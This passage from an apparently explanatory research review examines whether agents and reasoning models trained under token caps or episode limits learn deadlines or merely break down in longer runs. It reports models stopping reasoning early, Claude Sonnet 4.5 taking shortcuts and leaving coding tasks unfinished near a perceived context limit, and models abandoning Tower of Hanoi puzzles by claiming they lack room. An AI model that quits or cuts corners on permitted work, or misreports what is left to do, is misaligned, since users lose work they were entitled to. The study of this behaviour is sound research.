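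The models also wrote less on subjects they hadn't trained on, but their scores fell less there. On GPQA, Qwen trained at 8k wrote 4.6k tokens on average, compared with 11.2k for the original model, and lost 2.2 points at the largest budget. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it wrote 8.3k instead of 38.3k and lost 1.0 point, so many of the original model's tokens there had apparently done little to improve its score.

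### What teaches a model to stop early

To find the cause, Zavidnyi and colleagues retrained Qwen several times and changed one part of the training each time. The table shows the change in AIME accuracy relative to the original model, which scored 9.2% with 8k tokens and 78.8% with 64k.

| Training | With 8k tokens | With 64k tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO with an 8k cap | +41.3 | −22.3 |
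| Extra penalty for answers that come close to the cap | +35.0 | −28.8 |
| Attempts that reach the cap left out of the update | +29.2 | −19.1 |
| Attempts that reach the cap made to give a short answer | −2.2 | −1.6 |
| Easier problems, which seldom need 8k tokens | +11.6 | −6.8 |
| Strong penalty for moving away from the original model | +23.2 | −8.6 |
| Imitation of its own answers that ended naturally within 4k | −1.4 | +4.3 |
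| Imitation of its own answers cut off at 4k | +9.3 | −38.4 |

Leaving cut-off attempts out of the update removed their penalty, but the model's accuracy still stalled, probably because it learned only from attempts short enough to finish. Forcing an answer from cut-off attempts nearly eliminated the loss at 64k tokens, but it also eliminated the entire gain at 8k. None of the changes kept both the full gain at the cap and the original model's accuracy at large budgets.

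The last two rows involve no reinforcement learning. Zavidnyi and colleagues used ordinary supervised training to make the model imitate its own correct answers. In one version, they kept answers that had ended naturally within 4k tokens. In the other, they took longer attempts, cut the working at 4,096 tokens, prompted the model for a final answer and kept the attempts that got it right. Both sets contained only short answers, and both versions trained for the same number of steps. Training on the naturally short answers raised the score by 4.3 points, which is within the margin of error. Training on the cut-off answers lowered it by 38.4 points with 64k tokens.

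Models can therefore learn to stop early from examples in which the working breaks off and jumps to an answer, without any reward that runs out at a certain point. But all these models are small, each retrained version in the table is a single run, and the reinforcement-learning runs all used GRPO or a variant of it.

### Forcing a model to continue

A tester can also make a model keep reasoning when it tries to stop. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, with worked reasoning collected from one of Google's models. Whenever their model was about to end its reasoning, they blocked the end marker and inserted the word "Wait". The model then often rechecked its answer and sometimes corrected it.

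On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the model solved 15 without this intervention, 16 when Muennighoff and colleagues blocked the marker twice, and 17 at best. The gains flattened out by the sixth block, and blocking the marker too often sent the model into repetitive loops. The inserted word also mattered. When they blocked the marker twice and inserted nothing, AIME accuracy didn't change and GPQA accuracy fell from 57.6% to 55.1%.

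Muennighoff and colleagues trained their model by imitation, so there was no token limit past which it got no reward. It still fell into loops when made to write for longer than it otherwise would, which shows that a model can fail this way without having been trained under a limit.

*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) disputes how much the extra length helped. (This Wu did not write *Reasoning Cache*.) In the published outputs of *s1*, accuracy rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth, because the model kept switching between answers to the same problem. Wu also tried the method on four other models. A 32-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek's R1 scored 77.8% before "Wait" was inserted, and its score was the same after one and two insertions. It kept the same answer at least 97% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous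 response word for word in 87% of cases after the second "Wait".

Wu attributes most of the rising curve in *s1* to the opposite intervention, cutting the model's working short. Accuracy drops at small budgets because the model has to answer too soon, which makes extra length appear to help. Wu contrasts this with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which improved as it learned to write longer answers during reinforcement learning, limited only by the model's maximum length. So reinforcement learning doesn't always shorten answers. The results of Zavidnyi and colleagues on easier problems also suggest that the harm depends on how often the cap cuts off an attempt.

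Muennighoff and colleagues had left open whether forcing a model to keep reasoning would work better if it had been trained by reinforcement learning. Zavidnyi and colleagues tried this on Qwen trained with a 4k-token budget, inserting "Wait" up to four times with room for 64k tokens. Accuracy didn't change on AIME, but it rose by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on LiveCodeBench. They conclude that training had compressed the reasoning itself as well as teaching the model to stop sooner. The test was mild, though, because the forced model wrote only about 2,600 to 2,700 more tokens on average, whereas the original model averaged 27,300 on AIME. It remains unknown how the trained model would do if it reasoned at length again.

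### Long reasoning in short stretches

Wu, Qu and colleagues avoid both early stopping and unfamiliar lengths by splitting the reasoning into rounds. In each round, the model reasons for at most 16k tokens and then writes a summary of one or two paragraphs. The program discards the reasoning and gives the model the question again with the summary. The model may check the earlier result, try another approach or refine the old one before writing a new summary. Twelve rounds come to about 192k tokens, but no round is longer than those the model was trained on.

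The method works even without special training, because reaching a correct answer is easier from a summary of an earlier attempt than from nothing. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy on the November 2025 HMMT, a university-run mathematics tournament, rose by 17 points between 16k and 192k tokens.

Wu and colleagues then trained the model to reason from summaries, rewarding each round separately according to whether it ended in a correct answer. They also stored old summaries and used them as starting points, so the model could practise late rounds without first working through all the early ones. This resembles Pardo and colleagues' recommendation to vary the starting states. The table shows accuracy in percent.

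| Model | AIME 2025 | HMMT, November 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one pass of 16k | 46.0 | 39.8 | 40.9 | 23.3 |
| After ordinary GRPO, one pass of 32k | 54.8 | 48.3 | 42.1 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, one pass of 81k | 81.3 | 62.5 | 53.8 | 25.7 |
| Original with summaries | 59.4 | 56.7 | 46.3 | 29.5 |
| Trained on summaries, with summaries | 74.9 | 66.3 | 58.0 | 34.1 |

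The rows with summaries used 192k tokens on the first two tests and 256k on the others, so the comparison with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a specialised reasoning model, isn't at equal token budgets. Qwen3-4B-Thinking still scores higher on AIME. Wu and colleagues consider the other three tests more reliable because those tests came out after the training data and so were less likely to be in it. On HMMT, their model approached 70% with 512k tokens, 32 times the budget of a single round.

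This is the longest successful extension in these experiments, but it is weak evidence of how far ahead the model looks, because no reward passed from one round to a later one. Wu and colleagues call the training myopic. Each round is a familiar short task for the model, as each target is for the ball that pushes its cube to one target after another. Shortening the rounds to 8k tokens did no harm, even though about a fifth of them ended unfinished. At 4k, nearly half ended unfinished and accuracy dropped substantially.

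### Hurrying at the edge of the context window

An agent that writes software for hours runs into a different limit, its context window. This is the most text it can take in at once, including its instructions, the files it has opened and its own output. In September 2025, Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes the model as the first Cognition had seen that keeps track of its own context window.

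As the window filled, the model summarised its progress and settled on fixes sooner. It also took shortcuts and left tasks unfinished when it seemed close to the limit, even with plenty of room left. Its estimates of the remaining tokens were precise but consistently too low. Cognition calls this "context anxiety" and found that reminders helped only if they appeared at both the beginning and the end of the prompt.

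Cognition had more success when it enabled a version of the model with a million-token window but capped its use at 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved normally. It could use the same amount of text as before and only the apparent limit had changed, so the shortcuts must have depended on the apparent limit. If a long context alone had made the model perform worse, the larger window wouldn't have helped. Cognition gives no measurements for this.

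Anthropic had the same trouble with Sonnet 4.5. An Anthropic engineering post about building applications with long-running agents reports that the model wrapped up its work too early, even when the surrounding software summarised the older part of the conversation to make room. The engineers had to clear the context window and start a fresh agent with written notes from the last one. With the next model they used, Opus 4.5, the behaviour largely disappeared and they dropped the resets, so a nearly full window evidently doesn't force a model to finish early. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the behaviour as gone and the resets as "dead weight".

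*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models give up, claiming to lack room. It tested six models on 270 versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 12 disks take 4,095. At ten tokens a move, writing out that solution would take about 41,000 tokens, which is within the models' limits of roughly 60,000 to 128,000.

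A panel of language models read the reasoning and flagged statements that the task was too long to complete. By this measure, giving up because of length accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures, 66% of DeepSeek R1's and 42% of Kimi K2 Thinking's, but only 11% of those of Sonnet 4.5, the model that had caused problems for Cognition. Hurrying on a long coding job and refusing a long puzzle may therefore be separate tendencies.

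Afterwards the researchers asked each model how many tokens its solution had taken. Models that had complained about length overestimated by 24%, and the others underestimated by 19%. When models complained, their accuracy was 15 percentage points lower, after controlling for the model and the number of disks, and their correct answers were 54% longer. These are correlations, and a model might complain more when it is already getting lost.

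Igbinedion and colleagues then fine-tuned another model, gpt-oss-20b, on correct solutions that contained no such complaints. They trained it on even numbers of disks and tested it on odd ones. With five disks, the rate of complaints fell from 28% to 12% and accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%. With seven disks, complaints fell from 63% to 34% but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%. This resembles the quick-tuning test for goal misgeneralization. A little training fixed some of the five-disk failures, so those probably came from unwillingness. Most of the seven-disk failures seem to come from a lack of skill, even though the model had often complained about the length.

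### Long runs that go wrong without a clear limit

Long inputs can lower performance even without a deadline. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding, and found that a longer context lowers performance even if the model finds the relevant information. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) reports that long contexts can also lead models to give premature, uncertain answers. Such answers could easily be mistaken for those of a model hurrying to meet a deadline. The paper finds that managing the context better reduces the problem.

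*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether an agent can keep running a simulated vending machine over a long period. Each part of the job is simple, yet performance often deteriorates over long runs. Since the individual tasks don't get harder, the length of the run must matter, but a falling balance alone doesn't show how. The agent may lose track of what it has already done, repeat an early mistake, or act differently as its context window fills. To separate these explanations, a tester would have to compare when each run goes wrong with when the window fills, then repeat the runs with windows of different sizes.

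The successor, Vending-Bench 2, extends the business to a simulated year. In a version called Arena, several agents compete, each running one machine. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending-business benchmark, notes that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail, so it also tracks performance over time.

A business that runs for a fixed year would be a good test of whether an agent's goal has a deadline, if the agent knows the end date. Stock that arrives in the last week may never sell, so an agent whose goal ends with the year should stop reordering in time. An agent that has merely become less competent might reorder too much or too little at any date.

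### Nobody outside knows where the limit is

Developers of commercial models rarely publish the token caps or episode lengths they used in training, so outside testers can't tell when a model has passed its training limit. Even for Qwen's open models, Wu, Qu and colleagues had to estimate the cap. Nearly all answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct ended within 16k tokens, so they took 16k as the training budget.

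Zavidnyi and colleagues knew their caps, and their results show how rough such an estimate can be. Gemma's average answer was close to its cap in both cases. Qwen's averaged 5.0k tokens with a 4k cap and 6.2k with an 8k cap, so doubling the cap made its answers only about a quarter longer. Someone who saw only Qwen's answers would place the first cap too high and the second too low. A tester who infers the cap from early stopping also can't use that cap to show that the model stops early because of it, since the argument would be circular.

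An agent's context window size is usually public, but it may differ from the length of its training episodes. Testers should at least record which limit ended a run. In its documentation for Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic distinguishes a response that stopped because it filled the context window from one that reached the maximum length the user requested.

### A deadline or a habit about length

A token cap limits how long the model can work, but the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. Training under an 8k cap is therefore equally consistent with the goal of answering correctly and the goal of answering correctly within 8k tokens. Given 64k tokens, a model with the first goal should keep working on a hard problem past 8k if it can tell that it has room, while a model with the second should stop at about 8k even if it has to guess.

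The capped Qwen models do stop early, but several findings suggest a habit of finishing after a certain amount of working. Some of their correct answers arrive after the cap, when a strict deadline would make them worthless. Training models to imitate cut-off answers, without any reward, also makes them stop early. Telling the models their budget in the prompt makes little difference. To meet a precise deadline, a model would also need to track its token use accurately, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that their model couldn't reliably count its tokens even after they had trained it to. The models might still track the cap roughly, and Zavidnyi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't determine whether a model represents the cap or has simply shifted towards shorter answers.

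Sonnet 4.5's hurrying is a better candidate for evidence of a goal with a deadline, because its timing changed when Cognition changed the apparent limit. But a context window is a real constraint, and an agent that cared about the distant future would also hurry if it expected to run out of room. The model's preparations for after the window closes are more informative. Cognition saw it write more notes for later use as the limit approached, and an agent whose goal ended with its window would not need them. The notes could also be a trained routine. They often left out important details, and in some runs the model spent more tokens on its summaries than on the problem.

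## Comparing the cases: how a breakdown can look like a deadline

Sonnet 4.5 hurried as it approached a limit that it could at least roughly detect. Most of the other agents could not detect one, and their behavior in long runs usually has another explanation.

| Case | Limit in training | Could it perceive time? | What happened in longer runs | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper with a clock | 300 steps | Yes, from an input | Leapt just before step 300, in a way that would end in a fall | A real deadline |
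| Hopper, bootstrapping through timeouts | 200 steps | No clock input | Reached a million steps seven times, but usually fell much earlier | Steady errors |
| Hopper, timeouts as endings | 200 steps | No clock input | Always fell by step 7,238 | Steady errors, with less skill |
| Ball pushing a cube | 50 steps | No clock input | Reached up to 36 targets in 1,000 steps | The same situation kept coming back |
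| Monster Gridworld agent | 25 steps | Only from the number of monsters left | Kept collecting useless shields | A preference that training hadn't corrected |
| Monster Gridworld agent | 100 steps | Only from the number of monsters left | Switched to apples as intended | Training had covered the situation |
| Atari agents under SABER | None in practice | No clock input | Endless play, loops, frozen games, scores that reset | Clipped rewards, weak exploration, emulator faults |
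| Atlantis agent | Gym's limit, until its designers removed it | No clock input | Scored 62 million, then lost several games quickly | It was still learning and forgot the opening |
| Rats | Food after 5 or 30 seconds | Yes | Pressed most near the expected time, then less | A learned interval |
| Interval-copying agents | 100 frames | Yes, through memory or gaze | Accurate on new intervals with memory, worse without | A clock that carried over |
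| Small reasoning models | 1k to 8k tokens | Perhaps, from their own output | Stopped early and stopped improving | A habit of short working |
| Model reasoning in rounds | 16k tokens a round | Perhaps, from its own output | Kept improving up to 192k tokens and beyond | Each round was a familiar length |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Unknown | Yes, roughly | Hurried near the apparent limit, but not when Cognition raised it | A response to the perceived limit |

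The best evidence of learned timing comes from the hopper with a clock, the rats and Sonnet 4.5. All three could tell the time, and their behavior changed before or around the expected moment. The SABER agents, which trained without a cap, are in the table only for comparison.

### A constant chance of falling

Suppose a walking robot has a 0.1% chance of falling at every step, no matter how long it has been walking. The chance that it is still upright after n steps is 0.999ⁿ, so 74% of runs survive 300 steps, 37% survive 1,000 and about one in 22,000 survives 10,000. This decline would happen even if the robot couldn't track time and its goal had no time limit. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, include this effect among the ways a longer test lowers success.

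A robot with a 0.1% chance of falling at each step lasts 1,000 steps on average. If it trained with T = 1,000, a tester would find that it typically falls around its time limit. Such a match is less of a coincidence than it seems, because training offers little reward for making a robot much steadier than its episodes require. With T = 300 and timeouts treated as endings, a robot with a 0.1% failure rate finishes 74% of its episodes, and one with a 0.01% rate finishes 97%. Cutting the rate tenfold again adds less than three points. Robots that train on short episodes may well fall sooner in long runs as a result.

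A plot of how many runs survive doesn't separate this from a change at T very well. The failure rate per step, which statisticians call the hazard, does so better:

$$h(t) = \frac{\text{runs that fail at step } t}{\text{runs still going at step } t}$$

The table compares a robot whose failure rate stays at 0.1% with one whose rate triples after step 1,000.

| Step | Still running, rate always 0.1% | Still running, rate 0.3% after step 1,000 |
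|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 37% |
| 1,100 | 33% | 27% |
| 1,500 | 22% | 8% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 2% |

Both columns fall from the start, and on a graph the second would show only a bend at step 1,000. The hazard is flat for the first robot and jumps for the second. Of 1,000 runs, about 368 reach step 1,000. In the next 100 steps, about 35 of them fail if the hazard stays constant and about 95 if it triples, which is a clear difference. If the tester starts with only 20 runs, about seven reach the limit, and the expected number of failures is 0.7 or 1.9, too small a difference to tell the two cases apart.

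Pooling different agents can distort the hazard too. Suppose half the robots fail at 1% per step and the other half at 0.01%. The pooled rate starts at about 0.5% and drops to about 0.06% by step 300 because nearly all the less reliable robots have failed, even though no robot has improved. This decline could easily hide a real increase at T. The hoppers in the million-step tests came from 40 random seeds, so a pooled curve for them would have this problem.

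In games where an agent doesn't fall or die, the reward per step among the runs still going can play the same role. It can also drop even when there is no deadline. For instance, the emulator fault that Toromanoff and colleagues found in Asterix takes away a million points when the score reaches a million.

A jump in the hazard at T rules out a constant failure rate, but it doesn't establish a deadline, because several other things can also change at T.

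### States that only long runs reach

An agent that always starts at one end of a corridor and moves one cell per step, with T = 50, never sees the cells beyond the fiftieth during training. If it fails in those cells, it fails right after its time limit in every run, because it has no experience past that point. An agent that starts from random cells would have practised in the far part of the corridor and might keep walking past the limit.

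An agent can use some observations to estimate the time, and those same observations can take unfamiliar values past the training limit. Pardo and colleagues mention the distance a robot has covered as a clue to the time. If the robot observes that distance and moves at a steady speed, then at every step past T the distance is larger than any it observed in training. If the robot falls at that point, it may have used distance to learn a deadline, or its network may handle large distances badly. In the second case, a faster robot should fall after fewer steps, at about the same distance.

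The agent's own success can also create the unfamiliar situation. Shah and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* describes this as a distribution shift that the agent induces. In Monster Gridworld, the shift comes when the last monster dies, so a better fighter reaches it sooner. In Tree Gridworld, an untrained agent rarely chops a tree, so there are usually ten of them, and only a skilled agent ever encounters a world without trees. A more competent agent may therefore go wrong earlier in a run than a clumsy one, and a tester who takes early failure as a sign of low skill could misjudge it.

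Other changes build up slowly. If a walker's heading drifts a little at random at each step and nothing corrects it, the typical heading error grows with the square root of the number of steps, so it is about three times as large at the end of a run ten times as long. Performance would then fade gradually, with no abrupt change at step T.

### Clocks and memories beyond their range

A clock input leaves its trained range as soon as a run passes T, and it moves out of that range faster when T is small. A clock that runs from −1 at the start of the episode to 1 at the end moves by 0.002 per step when T = 1,000, so it reaches 1.2 after 100 extra steps. When T = 50, it reaches 1.2 after only five. If the out-of-range reading alone causes the breakdown, an agent trained on long episodes should get worse over tens or hundreds of extra steps, while one trained on short episodes may seem to collapse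 at the limit.

Training code normally clears a recurrent network's memory at the start of each episode, so the layers that read it were never trained on a memory more than T steps old. In a longer run, the memory can drift into a state unlike anything in training, even if the grid or patch of floor the agent sees looks the same at step 5,000 as at step 50. An observer who saw the agent act strangely in a familiar situation might reasonably suspect that it had stopped pursuing its goal.

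Learned clocks vary in how far they work past their training range. The memory that Deverett and colleagues examined counted upwards during an interval, and the agent could still reproduce intervals longer than those it trained on. Such a count probably stops working as a clock eventually, because the rest of the network reads an LSTM's memory through a function that flattens out at −1 and 1. Once the count is high enough, further increases barely change what the rest of the network receives. An agent at that point might act indefinitely as though it were very late in the episode.

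The rhythm that Pednekar and colleagues found repeats every few steps, so it could stay within its trained range in a run of any length. But once their agent had learned the task, it relied very little on its surroundings to keep time, so nothing on the screen would correct the rhythm if it slipped in a long run.

### When a wrong value estimate changes behavior

Some agents use their value estimate to choose actions, while others, such as PPO agents, use it only during learning. Once learning is off, a PPO agent's policy network picks every action, and a tester could delete the value network without changing what the agent does. A wrong value estimate may have pushed the policy in a bad direction during training, but it can't directly cause a failure at step T+1.

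In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues tested how far an agent's actions can differ from what its value estimate favors. They used CoinRun agents trained with PPO on levels where the coin was always next to the right-hand wall, where the episode ended. They compared the value estimate on 950 images with and without a coin. It was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no noticeable difference. Then they made the end wall permeable. An agent that followed its value estimate would have stopped at the wall, where the estimate was highest, or gone back to it. The agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there.

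A tester who read only the value estimate would have predicted the wrong behavior. The experiment also, in a sense, ran the agent past the end of an episode, though in space rather than time, because the agent kept going past a wall that no training episode had gone beyond.

Agents that learn by Q-learning, including Rainbow, do act on their value estimates, usually by taking the action with the highest value. An error matters only if it changes the ranking of the actions, so adding 5 to every value has no effect on behavior. But the ranking can be fragile when the reward is far away. With a discount of 0.99, a reward of 10 that is 50 steps away is worth 6.05, or 5.93 if the agent wastes two steps, so an error of 2% can reverse the choice. Zhou and colleagues point out that the advantage of any single action shrinks exponentially as the goal gets further away.

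In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) measured how errors in such estimates build up. Their test task, combination-lock, is a chain of states with two actions in each. The right action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end. They tried chains of 256 to 4,096 states and compared Q-learning that bootstraps after every step with a version that bootstraps only after 64 steps.

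As the chains got longer, the one-step version got worse faster than the other version. Both matched their own training targets about equally well, but the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values. Each one-step target includes the error in the next estimate, so errors accumulate backward from the end of the episode. In this task, the estimates were therefore worst at the start of an episode and best near its end, which gives no reason to expect a breakdown to begin at T.

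In this task, a bad estimate could also produce a loop. An agent that ranks the two actions correctly everywhere except at state 700 would climb to 700, drop back to the start and climb again for as long as it runs. If the tester watched only the first 600 steps, the agent would seem to play perfectly.

Agents that plan can also act on wrong estimates. Park and colleagues propose SHARSA, a method in which one network generates several intermediate goals, a value estimate determines which is best, and a second network steers the agent toward it. If the estimate is wrong, the second network could steer the agent skilfully to the wrong place. That would look like a wrong goal, although the error is in a prediction.

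### What a timeout does to the estimates

If training counts timeouts as endings, the value estimates near the limit are wrong if the agent is meant to continue past it. For example, a robot might earn 1 for every step and never fall, with T = 1,000 and a discount factor of 0.99. Without a limit, its true value is always 100. The table shows what a well-trained value network should learn.

| Steps left before T | Bootstrapping through the timeout | Timeout as an ending, time visible through distance | Timeout as an ending, no clue to the time |
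|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 95 | 91 |
| 100 | 100 | 63 | 91 |
| 10 | 100 | 9.6 | 91 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 91 |

The last column assumes that the robot meets the same states at all times in the episode, so its network learns a single estimate for each state that is a compromise across those times. In the middle column, the robot has no clock, but the distance it has covered indicates the time, so the estimate falls as the time limit approaches, as if no reward were possible after it.

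Training sets no target for any state beyond T. The network that learned to predict 63, 9.6 and 1 as the limit approached will probably keep predicting low values after it, though the robot would still earn 1 per step. The network with no information about the time will keep predicting about 91. Both learned from the same objective, which ended at T, so a tester who took the low predictions as indifference and the high ones as lasting interest would be wrong about at least one of the networks.

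A low value estimate past T is weak evidence of indifference for other reasons too. It may be a correct forecast, since a robot that is losing its balance can expect little future reward even if its goal is to walk forever. It may also come from an unnoticed programming mistake. With PPO, the estimate need not affect the robot's actions. Even in an agent that chooses actions by their estimated value, lowering every estimate by the same amount would not change which action it picks.

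### Training, planning and evaluation horizons

Recent work on long tasks separates several lengths that people often treat as a single "horizon". Zhou and colleagues distinguish the training horizon (how distant the agent's training goals are), the planning horizon (how distant the next goal is when the agent acts) and the evaluation horizon (how long the whole test lasts). Park and colleagues instead distinguish how far back learning must carry information about reward from how far ahead the policy must aim. Running an agent past its limit lengthens the evaluation horizon but doesn't necessarily lengthen the others, as the cube-pushing ball showed.

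Zhou and colleagues ran an experiment that changed only the training horizon. They trained policies that take a goal as part of their input, using recorded data from simulated robot-arm tasks such as stacking cubes. They then tested every policy with a perfect planner that gave it a series of nearby goals, always the same distance away. Policies trained to imitate the data did much worse on these nearby goals if they had trained on distant ones. The drop was smaller for policies trained with reinforcement learning, by an amount that depended on the algorithm.

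Their explanation is that a distant goal gives little information about what to do next. If a robot has to put three cubes in three places, there can be six orders in which to move them, all ending in the same arrangement, so the final arrangement doesn't determine which cube to pick up first. A network trained on many such goals learns to rely more on the current situation and less on the goal, even when the goal is close. Zhou and colleagues partly undid this by training the long-horizon policy to match how a short-horizon policy responds to changes in the situation. In tests where the robot had to move one cube and ignore two others, success rose from 18% to 74%.

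If an agent trained with a longer time limit does worse within that limit than one trained with a shorter limit, the cause may be a damaged skill rather than its goals. In these experiments, training with longer goals damaged a basic skill. But the policies learned from recordings, with no time limit of the usual kind, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a hopper.

Shortening the training horizon can itself cause failures. Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that learn from recorded segments of H steps, cut from longer episodes. In one of their examples, a greedy action earns 1 at every step but triggers a large penalty after the horizon ends. With H = 10 and a penalty of 100, the greedy agent collects 11 points and then loses 100, while a patient one ends with 0. Training on the short segments favors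 the greedy agent. A tester would see steady success and then a large loss just past the training length, caused by actions taken much earlier.

In another example, the agent's first move decides whether it earns a reward at the end, but every recorded segment starts after that move and stops before the end. The recordings look the same whichever first move the agent made, so no amount of this data can teach it to choose correctly. If it chose wrongly, it might look indifferent to distant rewards, even though the mistake came from data that never linked the move to the reward.

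These proofs cover small invented tasks, without experiments, and follow almost directly from the assumption that the learner never sees the decisive step. They don't show how often that assumption holds in real tasks. Park and colleagues found that shortening the horizon often helps in practice. They trained standard methods on up to a billion recorded steps of four hard simulated robot tasks, and none of the methods solved all four. Networks up to 35 times larger didn't fix this. Bootstrapping less often, or splitting a distant goal into nearer ones, improved results on many of the tasks, though no method mastered them all.

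### When competence hides a deadline

A tester can also make the opposite mistake and take steady, skilful behavior as proof that an agent has no deadline. An agent can act on a deadline only if it can estimate when the deadline is and has something to gain by acting differently beforehand.

A hopper needs to tell the time to learn to leap just before the time limit. Suppose each step earns 1, the time limit T is 300 steps, and a leap earns an extra 5, after which the hopper earns nothing. (These are round numbers for illustration, without a discount.) A hopper with an exact clock should leap at the end. A hopper that can't tell the time would lose about 150 steps of reward on average by leaping at a random moment, and gain only 5. It will therefore learn never to leap, even though its training counted nothing after step 300.

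Even with a fairly good clock, the hopper might not benefit from leaping near the time limit. Suppose it has learned to count steps in its memory, with a typical error of 30 steps around the limit. When its count reaches 300 and the episode is still running, about 24 steps remain on average, so a leap would still lose more reward than it gains. The hopper does best to keep hopping until the episode stops. Agents with a vaguer sense of time, such as a memory with a spread of a third of the delay, would have even less reason to leap.

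Longer limits and stronger discounts make it harder still to detect a deadline from an agent's behavior. Pardo and colleagues suggest both as reasons why agents without a clock often perform well even when the time limit is part of the task. All these hoppers would continue past step 300 without stumbling, and they would look just like one trained to hop forever.

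## An experiment that separates a deadline from a breakdown

To tell such hoppers apart, a tester needs a task in which a deadline changes what an agent should do long before time runs out. In 2023, Carlsmith called for experiments along these lines, using agents that don't yet understand they are in training, to measure how far ahead they care about outcomes after training on episodes of different lengths. He thought researchers could adapt the goal-misgeneralization experiments fairly easily, though some tests would need agents with enough sense of time to choose between x gold coins now and y gold coins later.

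No one seems to have published an experiment that trains agents under several time limits, checks whether the time at which their behavior changes shifts with the limit, and also rules out a loss of skill. A few experiments do some of this.

### The closest published test

In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) trained agents with an LSTM and a clock input to search a six-by-six grid for three hidden rewards. The small reward was always in the same place, the medium one in any of five places, and the large one in any of eleven. An agent that reached a reward went back to its starting corner and could collect the same reward repeatedly until the episode ended.

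Agents trained with a short time limit walked to the small, safe reward every time, while agents trained with longer limits first searched for the medium reward, or even the large one. The searching agents switched to the small reward when too little time remained to reach the one they had been fetching. This switch came before the limit, as we would expect if the agents were acting on a deadline.

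Lange and Sprekeler also ran agents for shorter or longer than their training limit, and the reward per step fell as the gap between the two lengths grew. This could happen without a deadline or a loss of skill. An agent trained on 10 steps and run for 100 can keep walking competently to the small reward and still do badly, because searching for a larger one is worthwhile only in a longer run. Lange and Sprekeler didn't change the clock separately from the agent's surroundings, or check whether the late switch to the small reward moved with the limit.

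They did find a good reason not to average over training runs. In a simpler task, the agent chooses T times between an option that always pays 0 and an uncertain one. The uncertain option's average payoff μ changes from episode to episode and is usually negative. If the agent tries it n times and then settles on whichever option looks better, its expected total is

$$-n + \mathbb{E}\left[(T-n)\,\mu\,p(\hat{\mu}>0)\right]$$

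where p(μ̂ > 0) is the chance that the agent's estimate of μ comes out positive. The first term is the cost of trying, and the second grows with the time left to use what the agent found out. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks at a setting where trying was only just worthwhile. One group of networks never tried the uncertain option, and the rest explored it and learned from it. The average over all 1,000 describes neither group.

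*Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) reports a similar experiment with web-browsing agents trained under limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps. The agent with the 5-step limit often ended its tests early, although it was allowed many more steps. Its training method used only successful runs, none longer than five steps, so a habit of working briefly would explain the early endings as well as a deadline would. *Tape* used a single training limit, so it can't show whether any behavior changes with the limit.

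### A planting task

The following design is a proposal that nobody has run, and all its numbers, including the results, are made up.

An agent works in a large field. It loses 1 point when it plants a sapling and gains 3 points 20 steps later if the run is still going. The sapling then turns into a stump that the agent has to walk around. The agent also finds mushrooms, which give 1 point immediately. A skilled agent needs about two steps to reach a free spot and plant, so it plants about 10 saplings in 20 steps.

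The tester trains agents with limits of 50, 100 and 200 steps, with and without a clock input, and treats the timeout as a real ending. Each of the six groups has 30 random seeds, for a total of 180 agents. The experiment is modest in scale. Lange and Sprekeler's grid agents took up to five hours each on ordinary processors, and Brown and Young tested each of their agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments. After training, the tester switches learning off and runs every agent for 400 steps.

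A sapling planted at step t yields its 3 points only if t + 20 is no later than T, so the last worthwhile planting step is 30, 80 or 180, depending on the time limit. Every sapling planted after that loses a point. The test also needs a discount factor above about 0.947. Below that, the 3 points are worth less than 1 at planting time, and no agent should plant at all. At 0.99 they are worth about 2.45.

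| What the agent learned, or what went wrong | T = 50 | T = 100 | T = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline at T | Stops at step 30 | Stops at step 80 | Stops at step 180 |
| Habit of stopping after 80% of the usual time | Stops at step 40 | Stops at step 80 | Stops at step 160 |
| Rolling horizon of 20 steps or more, or no end | Keeps planting | Keeps planting | Keeps planting |
| Rolling horizon under 20 steps | Never plants | Never plants | Never plants |
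| Steady error rate | Fades from the start | Fades from the start | Fades from the start |
| Unfamiliar fields or clock readings | Trouble after step 50 | Trouble after step 100 | Trouble after step 200 |

A tester who trained only with T = 100 couldn't distinguish a deadline from the 80% habit. The point at which agents start having trouble with unfamiliar fields also moves with the limit, because agents with longer episodes have seen more. But that trouble starts after the limit, whereas an agent with a deadline stops planting 20 steps before it. The tester can then change the payback time and train new groups. Agents with a deadline should stop planting at steps 40, 90 and 190 if the payback time is 10 steps, and at steps 10, 60 and 160 if it is 40 steps. A breakdown in skill wouldn't be expected to follow T minus the payback time.

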